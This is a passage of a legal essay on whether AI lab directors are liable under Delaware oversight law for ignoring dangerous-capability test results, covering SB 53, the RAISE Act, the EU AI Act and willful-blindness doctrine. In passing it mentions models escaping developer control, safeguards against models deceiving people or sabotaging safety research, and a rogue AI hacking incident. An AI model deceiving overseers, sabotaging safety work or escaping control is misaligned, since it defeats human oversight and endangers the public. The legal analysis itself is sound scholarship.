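An AI lab's release schedule might raise the same issue. If directors knew that testers were short of time and still approved an ambitious date, that would be a business decision on Zurn's reasoning. It would be different if they knew that releasing the model on that date would violate a statutory testing requirement.

### When can directors trust the experts?

Most directors cannot judge for themselves whether a virology test was well designed. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely on reports in good faith, but it covers an outside expert's report only if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

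In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for a stockholder to overcome this protection. The stockholder can show, for instance, that the directors did not really rely on the expert, that they relied on the expert in bad faith, or that they missed something so obvious that they were grossly negligent regardless of the expert's advice. At a company with an exculpation clause, though, gross negligence alone would not make the directors pay damages.

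A lab's directors would have a weak defense if they relied on a cybersecurity firm to test for biological weapons capabilities when it had never done such a test, or on a firm that management had picked because it never found anything. Being paid by the lab would not normally disqualify an evaluator, since companies pay nearly all of their outside experts.

Section 141(e) protects directors when they rely on a report. If an evaluator tells them a model is dangerous and they release it anyway, they cannot defend the release by pointing to the report they rejected. They would have to rely on the business judgment rule and explain why they disagreed, perhaps because other experts had convinced them the test was flawed.

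### A result close to the threshold

Law360's *Operational AI Washing* (June 2026) notes that no final Delaware decision had yet applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. Any account of how these rules would work at a lab is therefore an inference from cases about planes, drugs and bad investments.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a lab's frontier safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate on a stand-in weapons task by 25 percentage points. In a trial, 14 of 30 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 30 succeed without it, a measured uplift of 20 points. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44 points, so the model might not help at all or might far exceed the threshold. The safety team explains this to a committee of three directors and recommends better filters.

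Suppose that a year after the model's release, someone uses it to try to make a biological weapon. The lab pays a large settlement, and a stockholder sues the directors. Suppose also that the court accepts that this danger was a legal risk, which is far from certain.

The stockholder would have a good argument that the warning was connected to the harm, since the test measured the ability the attacker used. It is more doubtful that the warning was clear enough. The directors would say that a result below the threshold was what Zurn called a yellow flag. The stockholder would answer that the lab had set the threshold itself, that the result was too uncertain to be reassuring, and that the safety team had asked for action.

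The number of directors who knew would also matter. The stockholder normally has to show that at least half the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, and courts examine this director by director. If the board has nine members and only the three on the committee saw the result, the stockholder has to show that at least two others could not decide fairly. Those two might include an executive who knew about the test, or a director with close ties to someone likely to be liable. Keeping bad news inside a small committee can therefore protect the whole board from a lawsuit, even if the committee's members behaved badly.

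What the directors did next would probably decide the case.

If the directors **delayed the release**, a red-flags claim would be very weak. Zurn counted Boeing's postponed production targets as evidence of good faith. Another stockholder might complain that the delay let a competitor take the lab's customers, but that would challenge an ordinary business decision. The delay would help less if the board released the same model three months later without having changed or learned anything, because the original warning would still be unanswered.

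**Adding safeguards** would also protect the directors well. If the lab installed the filters its safety team had recommended and the attacker got around them, this would be a failed attempt to fix the problem, as at Marriott. But if testers had told the committee before the release that they could bypass the filters in an afternoon, the directors would have received a new, more specific warning and would need to respond to it as well.

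**Ordering a second test** has support in *Marchner*. When the fraud allegations emerged, B. Riley's audit committee asked the company's existing law firm to investigate whether B. Riley was involved. The auditor worried about using existing counsel, so the committee hired a second firm. The stockholder complained that this firm had worked for companies in B. Riley's portfolio, but Will thought that hiring two firms ruled out any reasonable inference of bad faith.

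A second test might still be inconclusive, however. If the lab recruited 150 novices for each group and got the same success rates, the confidence interval would still run from about 9 to 31 points, which includes the threshold. A sensible board would decide in advance what to do if the answer remained unclear. If it released the model while the test was still running, it could hardly present the test as a precaution. If it kept ordering tests until one gave a comfortably low result, a judge might well think it was looking for an excuse.

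**Releasing the model without discussion** would give the stockholder the best case by far. The committee's papers would contain the warning and the recommendation, but the minutes would record no discussion of either. Section 141(e) would not help the directors much, because the experts had asked for filters and the directors had not provided them. They could still argue that they considered the result a yellow flag and left the details to management. A judge might accept this, especially if the directors had responded to earlier warnings, but it would be a risky defense.

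The same directors would be much safer from liability if they had spent an hour on the result, heard the arguments for and against release, and concluded in good faith that the remaining risk was acceptable and the release lawful. Under Delaware law, honestly considering the danger would count in their favor, even if they decided to do nothing more about it and the model remained just as dangerous.

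The directors might also have been safer with a vaguer report. If the committee's slide had said only that the biology tests were complete and one result was under review, the stockholder would struggle to show that the directors knew what the problem was.

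## Does a dangerous capability count as a legal risk or only a business risk?

A model's ability to help someone build a weapon is probably only a business risk until a law imposes a duty related to it. A legal risk is the chance that the company breaks the law, and a business risk is the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly. When the Court of Chancery decided the SolarWinds case in 2022, it knew of no Delaware ruling that had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

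Whether a dangerous capability counts as a legal risk or only a business risk may decide whether the oversight duty matters to a lab's board at all. If it is only a business risk, directors are probably not liable for breaching the duty, whether they never ask about the danger or read an alarming report and release the model anyway. The duty would then give them little reason to seek or avoid knowledge of the danger.

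### Why courts stay out of business risk

In *Citigroup* (2009), stockholders sued the bank's directors over large losses on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The stockholders cited years of warnings, including falling house prices, rising foreclosures and billions of dollars in losses at competing banks. The board's risk committee met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims because the warnings were signs of a bad market, not of wrongdoing at the bank.

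Chandler doubted that a judge could tell bad judgment from bad luck. Directors may evaluate a risk correctly and still see their company suffer a huge, unlikely loss. People who know how a decision turned out also tend to exaggerate how predictable the result was. Chandler also argued that businesses earn returns by taking risks, and that directors would take too few if they had to pay for the ones that went wrong. He accepted that a stockholder might win such a case on some set of facts, but did not say what those facts would be.

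This reasoning fits a lab less well than a bank. Citigroup's stockholders had accepted the risk of losses in return for a chance of profit, whereas most victims of a biological weapon would have no stake in the lab. But a derivative suit is about the company's losses, so a court could still apply *Citigroup* without considering the victims.

In *ProAssurance* (2023), the directors saw experts' advice and let management depart from it. ProAssurance, an insurer, had sold malpractice coverage to TeamHealth, a large medical staffing company. ProAssurance's outside actuaries repeatedly recommended setting aside more money for claims than management did. They once estimated $65 million, and the company recorded $61 million. The claims turned out worse than management expected, and in February 2020 the company announced that its reserves for earlier years had been $51.5 million too low.

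The stockholders argued that hiring an expert and then ignoring the advice was bad faith. Vice Chancellor Will disagreed, because experienced underwriters may reasonably reject some of an actuary's advice. She also distinguished business risks, which she called "shades of gray," from legal compliance risks, which she called "black and white." The stockholders' lawyer had conceded that nothing the company did was illegal.

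A lab's directors could use this ruling if they turned down their safety team's request for better filters. They would say that they had heard the advice, disagreed with it and made a lawful decision.

Will also wrote the 2021 Marriott ruling, *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, which is the closest of the three to a lab's situation. Hackers had broken into the systems of Starwood, a hotel company that Marriott bought in 2016. Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity among the company's main risks, and in February 2017 it learned that Starwood's standards did not require compliance with the payment card industry's security rules. Banks impose those rules by contract, and no law requires companies to follow them. Will held that breaking a non-binding industry standard is not breaking the law.

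The stockholders also cited the Federal Trade Commission Act, which requires companies to keep data reasonably secure. They had no evidence that the directors knew what the commission required or that Marriott was falling short. A British regulator had fined Marriott £18.4 million under European privacy law, but nothing suggested that the directors had knowingly allowed a violation there either.

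For most of their history, frontier safety frameworks were like the payment card rules, in that violating one didn't necessarily violate the law. Labs published the frameworks voluntarily, so a board that knowingly ignored its lab's framework was breaking a promise.

Plaintiffs have two possible ways around these rulings. In *ProAssurance*, Will allowed that an "extreme hypothetical" might justify liability for ignoring a business risk, if the directors had acted in bad faith. An example might be a board that believed its model could help kill thousands of people and refused to discuss it. Zurn's test in the second Boeing case also covers warnings of a "corporate trauma", which could include a disaster that involved no lawbreaking. But the test comes from the Walmart opioid suit, which was about breaking drug laws, and a judge could easily read it to require some sign of illegality.

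### Directors cannot choose to break the law

A board is free to take risks unless it knows that the company is breaking the law. The best-known statement of this rule is in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011).

An explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. In 2008 the company had pleaded guilty to criminal charges, including willful violations of safety standards, over a fire that killed two miners at another of its mines. That year it had also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a federal suit alleging 4,500 violations of its water permits. Its chief executive publicly called it silly to think that regulators knew more about mine safety than he did.

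A settlement of an earlier stockholder suit had forced Massey's board to create a safety committee. The directors pointed out that the company's violation rate was close to the industry average. Strine thought a court would very probably let the stockholders' claims proceed anyway, because safety violations had continued after the guilty plea and the directors had plausibly made only a token effort. He reasoned that Delaware allows companies to pursue only lawful business, so a director cannot be loyal to a company while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

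In the ruling, Strine refused to block Massey's sale to a competitor. He did not decide whether Massey's directors were liable, and he expected that their state of mind would be hard to prove at trial. Later judges have nevertheless treated his statement of the rule as settled law.

Under this rule, directors face much more legal risk from a known violation than from a known danger. Directors who know that a model gives novices real help with a weapon can weigh that danger against the benefits of releasing it, as long as no law forbids the release. They can't make that trade-off if they know the release would violate a statute, even if the fine would be tiny compared with the model's revenue.

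### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

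- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping its developer's or user's control

SB 53 does not ban building or releasing a model that poses such a risk. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how the developer sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before a release. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

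The same weapons test can therefore have very different legal consequences:

| What happens | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The model helps novices, but by less than the framework's threshold | The developer may release it, with a public summary of the results |
| The model exceeds the threshold and has the safeguards the framework requires | The developer may release it, with the same summary |
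| The model exceeds the threshold and the developer releases it without those safeguards | A violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| The developer skips a test that its framework promises | Also a violation, with the same maximum penalty |
| The public summary is materially misleading | A violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
| The model helps cause an attack that kills more than 50 people | The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

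The invented lab's trial, with 30 novices in each group, measured an uplift of 20 percentage points against a threshold of 25. If the framework refers to the measured figure, the directors could lawfully reject the filters their safety team wanted. If two more novices had succeeded with the model, the uplift would have been about 27 points, and knowingly releasing the model without the filters would have broken California law. If the framework instead requires safeguards whenever the lab cannot rule out an uplift of 25 points, the original result would already require them, because its confidence interval ran up to 44 points.

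SB 53 also gives a lab a legal reason to run the tests it has promised. But it does not require the directors to see the results, and the lab's 15 days to report an incident start only when it discovers the incident.

Many serious events fall outside the reporting rule. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI.

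Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and $1 million is very little for a company of this size. The law may affect directors more than the company, because it can turn a decision that the business judgment rule would otherwise protect into a knowing violation.

### A quarterly delivery of bad news

SB 53 requires every large developer to give certain employees a way to report anonymously that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. The developer must update the employee each month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

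A director who reads such a report will find it hard to claim ignorance later, because the report comes from someone whose job involves safety, may allege an actual violation, and has the company's answer attached. Several reports about the same problem would resemble the repeated accusations in the AmerisourceBergen case more than the routine updates in the second Boeing case.

The provision covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have no right to use the channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. A laboratory result also need not reach the directors through this channel unless someone is worried enough to report it.

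A report may also describe a danger without alleging any violation. The directors would then know about the danger, but a court following *ProAssurance* could still treat it as a business risk.

### New York and Europe

Like California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

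New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act will add a second set of duties that a board could knowingly violate, with a shorter reporting deadline than the first.

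The European Union's AI Act requires companies offering the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that violate them.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it write a risk framework, test their models against that framework, and make someone, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing the risks. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Under the reasoning in the Marriott case, breaking the code would not in itself violate the law, but it could show that a developer had also failed to meet the AI Act's binding duties.

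A company would arguably find it harder to comply with the AI Act than with SB 53 by promising little, because the Act requires it to evaluate its models regardless of what it commits to in its own framework.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by writing one that is hard to break. For example, a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to violate, unlike a promise to apply particular filters above a 25-point uplift, which is easy to check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a system in which the government trusts companies to design their own risk practices and verifies what they claim. That system works poorly if the claims are too vague to verify.

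An early dispute shows how this might happen. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

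OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

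The dispute partly supports the objection. Unclear wording gave OpenAI a defense, but the framework was still specific enough for outsiders to make a detailed accusation. The dispute does not show that any lab has deliberately made its framework vaguer because of the law.

Ambiguity would help directors even more than it helps the company. SB 53 does not require intent for a violation of a framework, so the attorney general can collect a penalty by showing only that the company broke it. A stockholder suing the directors must show that they knew. If lawyers and safety staff had told the board that the safeguards were unnecessary, knowledge would be very difficult to prove, even if a court later decided that the advice was wrong.

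SB 53 does put some limits on how vague a framework can be. A framework that omitted thresholds or safeguards would not cover the required subjects, and a developer could not legally use misleading claims about safety to conceal a weak one. The public test summaries would also let outsiders compare what a lab found with what it did.

A larger gap is that developers can change their frameworks. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and explain it. A board that learned a release would violate the framework could approve a weaker framework and release the model within days. This appears to be lawful, provided the published explanation isn't misleading. It would turn a legal risk back into a business risk, but it would also create embarrassing evidence of the directors' motives.

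### Can a verdict make safety a legal matter?

Legal risk can come from jury verdicts as well as statutes. In a July 2026 talk, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) argued that verdicts over unsafe products can also bring safety within the oversight duty.

His main example is *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs, including endless scrolling and autoplay, that had harmed a teenage user. The jury awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. In internal documents, employees described addiction as a goal of the product.

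Gadinis argues that once a jury has found a design unreasonably dangerous, a board can no longer dismiss similar dangers as ordinary business risk, because an outside body has attached legal liability to them. Consumer safety then becomes central to the company, and the directors must monitor it, as Blue Bell's directors had to monitor food safety.

Gadinis sees the same pattern in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in August 2025 and amended that October. The complaint alleges that features of GPT-4o, such as its flattery and constant availability, encouraged psychological dependence. It also alleges that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. He reports no verdict or ruling on these allegations.

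The *Raine* complaint also names officers, and Gadinis connects this to the officers' oversight duty from the McDonald's case. But officers owe that duty to the company, so plaintiffs in an injury suit cannot enforce it.

His broader argument is plausible but goes further than Delaware courts have. A company can be negligent without violating any rule that its directors knew about, because a jury decides afterwards what was reasonable. Before the first verdict, it would be hard to call the directors' conduct a knowing violation. Directors who left the same design unchanged after several verdicts would have a weaker defense.

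In *Clem v. Skinner* (2024), a case about the pharmacy chain Walgreens, Will warned against treating every large legal loss as a failure of oversight. According to Wuertz and Teti, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, she wrote that stockholders should not sue "reflexively" whenever a class action succeeds or a company pays a large settlement. The court also held that a government investigation is not in itself a red flag.

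*K.G.M.* also differs from a weapons case because the jury found that the products' own design had harmed the person using them, while in a biological attack the lab would blame the criminal who misused its model. Seven suits against OpenAI over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are a closer comparison. According to Gadinis, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence eight months earlier, and a safety team urged the company's leaders to notify the authorities, but they deactivated the account instead. If such suits succeed, it will be harder to argue that a user's crime is never the developer's legal problem.

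State governments have started to make similar accusations. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly ignoring safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable. In November, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

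These suits are more useful to a stockholder than a single jury verdict, because public officials are alleging that the company broke the law. Although the allegations are unproven, OpenAI's directors can hardly deny knowing that regulators consider unsafe testing a legal matter.

### What would a Delaware court do?

Delaware courts do not yet appear to have applied *Caremark* to a failure to oversee AI. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an undated post about AI systems that improve themselves, also reports no known case involving such systems. It argues that SB 53 and *Caremark* now bind the same boards, since most leading developers have their headquarters in California and their legal home in Delaware. The post gets some details wrong. It misnames the SolarWinds case and attributes SB 53's penalties to the Office of Emergency Services, though only the attorney general can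 seek them.

Cybersecurity cases suggest how a court might treat dangerous capabilities, because judges already consider cybersecurity a central risk for some companies. Vice Chancellor Will wrote in the Marriott case that corporate governance must evolve as the law on cybersecurity develops. But the stockholders lost both that case and the SolarWinds case because they did not prove bad faith, which was required even though the risk was considered important.

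A court would probably treat SB 53 as a central compliance risk for a lab whose main business is selling frontier models. A board that never set up any reporting on compliance would look rather like Blue Bell's. But the board's duty would be to monitor whether the company follows its framework and reports what the law requires. It would not necessarily extend to dangers the framework leaves out, or to a result just below a threshold.

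The Stanford post compares a board whose lawyers never told it about its duties under SB 53 with one that heard about them and ignored them. It says only the second has "a bad faith problem". This is too generous to the first board, since directors who make no effort to learn about a central legal duty can also be acting in bad faith. But the second board would be much easier to sue. A memo explaining that a release violates the framework would give a stockholder evidence that the directors knew the law and knew their company was breaking it. That evidence was missing in the Marriott case.

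## Does deliberate ignorance protect a director?

Ignorance is a better defense for a director who never suspected a danger than for one who suspected it and blocked the test that would have confirmed it. Criminal courts have dealt with deliberate ignorance since the nineteenth century. They call it willful blindness, which means believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

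When a crime requires knowledge, the doctrine of willful blindness lets a prosecutor convict someone who deliberately avoided learning the facts. Willful blindness is not a crime in itself. Delaware's oversight duty has a different test, so a board that passes either test can still fail the other.

### A car from Tijuana

The best-known American case on deliberate ignorance is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because the offer didn't sound right. Jewell accepted, and later told a federal agent he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. In the trunk he noticed a "void" but did not investigate it, and it turned out to be a secret compartment containing 110 pounds of marijuana.

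Jewell argued that he could not be guilty of knowingly importing drugs unless he positively knew they were there. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority considered deliberate ignorance as culpable as knowledge, and noted that people ordinarily say they know things they aren't absolutely certain of. It also expected drug couriers to exploit any rule that excused them for not looking.

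The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. Under this section, people know a fact if they are aware of "a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe it isn't true. The drafters limited the rule to existing facts and excluded the future results of a person's conduct. A model's ability to help novices is an existing fact that a test could confirm. Someone using the model to kill people would be a future result, so directors would not "know" of it under this rule just because they thought it likely.

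Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented. He thought the jury should have heard explicitly that Jewell had to be aware of a high probability that drugs were present, and that an honest belief that there were none would clear him. Otherwise, he wrote, the instruction could cover a child who carries home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without wanting to know what is inside. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both points and tells jurors not to find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

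### A copied deep fryer

The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a Hong Kong appliance maker called Pentalpha bought a French company's deep fryer and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It chose a fryer sold overseas, which carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed the French company's patent and gave a favorable opinion.

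The patent law at issue required knowledge. A lower court had treated Pentalpha's deliberate disregard of a known risk that a patent existed as knowledge. The Supreme Court found that standard too loose and required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of such a risk but didn't. Eight justices thought the evidence against Pentalpha met even the stricter test, because they could see no reason to mislead the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

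*Global-Tech* matters to directors because it applied willful blindness outside criminal law, and because Pentalpha avoided the truth while appearing to look for it. A lab's board could do the same by hiring a respected evaluator but giving it only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The evaluator's report would be favorable but nearly worthless. Section 141(e) would not protect directors who arranged this.

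### Is refusing to know as bad as knowing?

The usual justification for the doctrine is the equal-culpability thesis, which holds that a willfully blind person is as blameworthy as one who knows. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of a car company's chief executive who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again. Sarch argues that if ignorance always excused people, they would have a clear incentive to commit crimes without learning the details.

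Husak and Callender (1994) object in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* that some willfully ignorant people are convicted without the state of mind the statute requires. If a legislature makes only knowing possession a crime, a court cannot fairly punish someone who lacked knowledge just because that person seems equally bad. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, made a similar objection in his lone dissent in *Global-Tech*. The objection is weaker against Delaware's rules for directors, because judges developed the oversight duty themselves and can define the state of mind it requires.

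Other critics doubt that all willful blindness is equally culpable. Kennedy found it hard to say whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as much to blame as one who knowingly presents perjury. He cited David Luban's "Contrived Ignorance" (1999) for the view that the answer may depend on why a person stays blind. Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that lawyers and doctors can be justified in cultivating ignorance about whether a client or patient is truthful. On this view, blindness is culpable only if the choice to remain blind was unjustified.

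Directors could have a good reason not to read some of a lab's test results. The full record of a biology trial might contain instructions that would help an attacker, so it makes sense to limit who sees it. But that risk would not justify a director refusing to learn whether the model passed.

In an earlier article, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), Sarch rejected the versions of the thesis proposed by Husak, Luban and Hellman, and based his own on a duty of reasonable investigation. A willfully ignorant person is already reckless, since acting despite a serious suspicion means taking an unjustified risk. Sarch argues that failing to investigate raises that recklessness to the level of knowing wrongdoing. Yaffe (2018) reaches a broader conclusion with a formal model in which knowledge matters because acting with that knowledge shows too little concern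 for other people. In the model, failing to inquire shows exactly the same lack of concern.

Sarch's narrower version fits directors unusually well because *Caremark* already requires them to try to stay informed. It can be hard to say, by contrast, how thoroughly a courier has to search a borrowed car.

### What Delaware asks instead

Delaware's test for bad faith focuses more on what directors knew about their own conduct than on what they believed about the danger. In *Disney* (2006), stockholders challenged a severance package of about $130 million for an executive who had spent little more than a year at the company. According to Open Casebook, the Delaware Supreme Court held that bad faith includes a "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", which is worse than simple inattention. An earlier version, quoted by Open Textbooks, described directors with a "we don't care about the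 risks" attitude. The court saw no substantive difference between the two definitions.

| | Willful blindness under *Global-Tech* | Bad faith in a Caremark claim |
|---|---|---|
| **What the person must believe or know** | That the fact is highly probable | That they are failing in their duty to monitor or respond; for red flags, they must also know of the warnings |
| **What the person must do** | Take deliberate steps to avoid confirmation | Make no genuine effort to monitor, or consciously fail to act on warnings |
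| **What follows** | A court treats the ignorance as knowledge, where the law requires knowledge | The conduct is itself a breach of the duty of loyalty |
| **Which dangers count** | Any fact the law requires the person to know | Probably only legal risks |

In a Delaware information-systems claim, the failure to look is itself the wrong. The court therefore does not have to explain, as a criminal court does, how an ignorant person can count as knowing.

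A red-flags claim is less straightforward, because it requires that directors knew of the warnings. *Marchner* rejected constructive knowledge, which covers what directors should have noticed. That doesn't settle whether willful blindness would be enough, since a willfully blind director has noticed something and avoided learning more. Pollman argues that corporate law's commitment to legal compliance supports holding directors accountable for willful ignorance. But the few oversight suits that had survived when she wrote mostly involved a complete lack of oversight or egregious lawbreaking.

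In October 2026 Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, proposed a general theory of corporate bad faith that would help a stockholder here. The CLS Blue Sky Blog lists his four forms of bad faith as intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, breach of the oversight duty, and waste, which means giving away company assets for practically nothing. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Rhee on a Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (2026), Rhee argues that intentional misconduct is the basic principle and the other forms are specific rules for recurring situations. He argues that the whole doctrine exists to stop directors from evading their duties through gaps in the ordinary rules.

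On this theory, a board that avoids knowledge in a new way could still be liable for intentional misconduct, even if its conduct fit neither kind of Caremark claim. Rhee also argues that stockholders need not prove an evil purpose, only that directors knew the aspect of their act that made it wrongful. Directors who cancel a test to avoid learning its result know what they are doing, even though they don't know what the test would have shown.

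Rhee separates private bad faith, which harms the company's interest in profit, from public bad faith, which harms its interest in obeying society's rules. If a lab's framework promises to test a model for weapons capabilities, skipping the test to save money would fit public bad faith, because California law requires the lab to follow its framework. If no law requires the test, a stockholder would have to argue that skipping it harmed the company's pursuit of profit, and courts are reluctant to second-guess such decisions.

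Judges may not adopt Rhee's theory. David Yosifon, another law professor, wrote that the meaning of bad faith "remains elusive", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Yosifon on Escaping Bad Faith* (2026).

### Three boards that do not know

Suppose three labs each release a model that helps novices with a weapon. In each case, someone misuses the model, the lab loses a lot of money, and a stockholder sues the directors. None of the boards has seen the result of a full test.

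Suppose a lab's safety team tells the directors that small trials suggest an uplift above the framework's threshold, and that a full trial would probably confirm it. The directors cancel the full trial and spend the money on computing power.

This is willful blindness under *Global-Tech* if the directors believed the safety team. Saying they wanted to save money might not help them, since the chief executive in Sarch's example also had another use for the money. Some federal appeals courts require proof that a defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense, but the Ninth Circuit does not. The directors would have a much better answer if they honestly thought the small trials were wrong. But none of the AI laws described so far makes it a crime to release a model known to be dangerous, so a prosecutor would have little use for the doctrine.

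In Delaware, the case would depend heavily on whether the company had promised the trial in its framework. If it had, and the directors knew, they knowingly caused the company to break California law, and the stockholder would not have to prove what the trial would have found. If the company had made no such promise, the directors could call the cancellation a business decision and might well win, even though they had behaved worse than either of the other boards.

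Cancelling the trial also comes too late to keep the directors ignorant. They have already heard a report on the small trials, and a stockholder can present it as a red flag.

If a board has never thought to discuss dangerous capabilities or safety law, and nobody has raised either subject with it, its directors are not willfully blind, because they hold no belief about the model and have taken no steps to avoid forming one.

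Directors who avoid learning about dangerous capabilities could still lose in Delaware if safety law is central to the lab, because a judge could infer from their silence, as in the Blue Bell case, that they made no good-faith effort to oversee safety. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, made a similar point about Nvidia's board and its chief executive: "If they never asked him, that is the Caremark problem."

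At trial, though, the directors could try to show that the subject had never occurred to them, which would make their ignorance careless rather than deliberate. That testimony would embarrass directors whose company publishes safety frameworks, and a judge might not believe it.

A board might let management decide what it learns about safety. Its safety committee meets twice a year and hears whatever the chief executive chooses to present, and the presentations have been reassuring.

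Of the three boards, this one has the best chance of avoiding liability under both tests. Its directors have no reason to believe the model is dangerous, and even a weak committee is some evidence of effort, as it was in the SolarWinds case.

The directors would lose much of this protection if they had told the chief executive to keep bad results away from them. That instruction is deliberate, and a director would not normally give it without suspecting that there was something to hide. But if the directors thank the chief executive for short, cheerful presentations and grow impatient with long ones, management may withhold bad results without being told to, leaving no evidence of a decision.

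### Avoiding suspicion before it starts

Directors are hardest to hold liable when they arrange not to know about a danger before they have any reason to suspect it. Suppose a young lab's models can barely write a coherent essay. Its board decides that test results will go to the chief executive and directors will receive a yearly statement on whether the company is following its safety framework. Three years later the lab has a dangerous model, and the directors honestly have no belief about whether it is dangerous.

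The directors do not meet the first requirement of *Global-Tech* because they never believed that danger was highly probable. Rollin Perkins, a criminal law scholar quoted in the *Jewell* dissent, criticized the Model Penal Code for a similar gap. The Code did not cover a buyer who had notice that goods might be stolen but deliberately avoided finding out before he formed any belief. The board in this example is even safer than Perkins's buyer, because it had no notice of anything when it set up the arrangement.

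Critics have suggested lowering the required level of suspicion. Husak and Callender imagine a foreigner who pays two tourists to carry two suitcases and tells them that one is empty, but not which. Neither tourist can think it highly probable that a particular suitcase contains contraband, yet both seem willfully ignorant. Directors could be in a similar position if they knew that one of the lab's several new models had alarmed testers and chose not to ask which.

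Sarch would count someone as willfully ignorant if they think there is a 30–40% chance of drugs in a suitcase and deliberately avoid checking. He adds that the required probability may depend on how much harm is at stake. This makes sense for weapons, because a director who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a model could help kill thousands of people has a strong reason to ask for a test. But *Global-Tech* requires a high probability and doesn't lower that threshold for larger harms.

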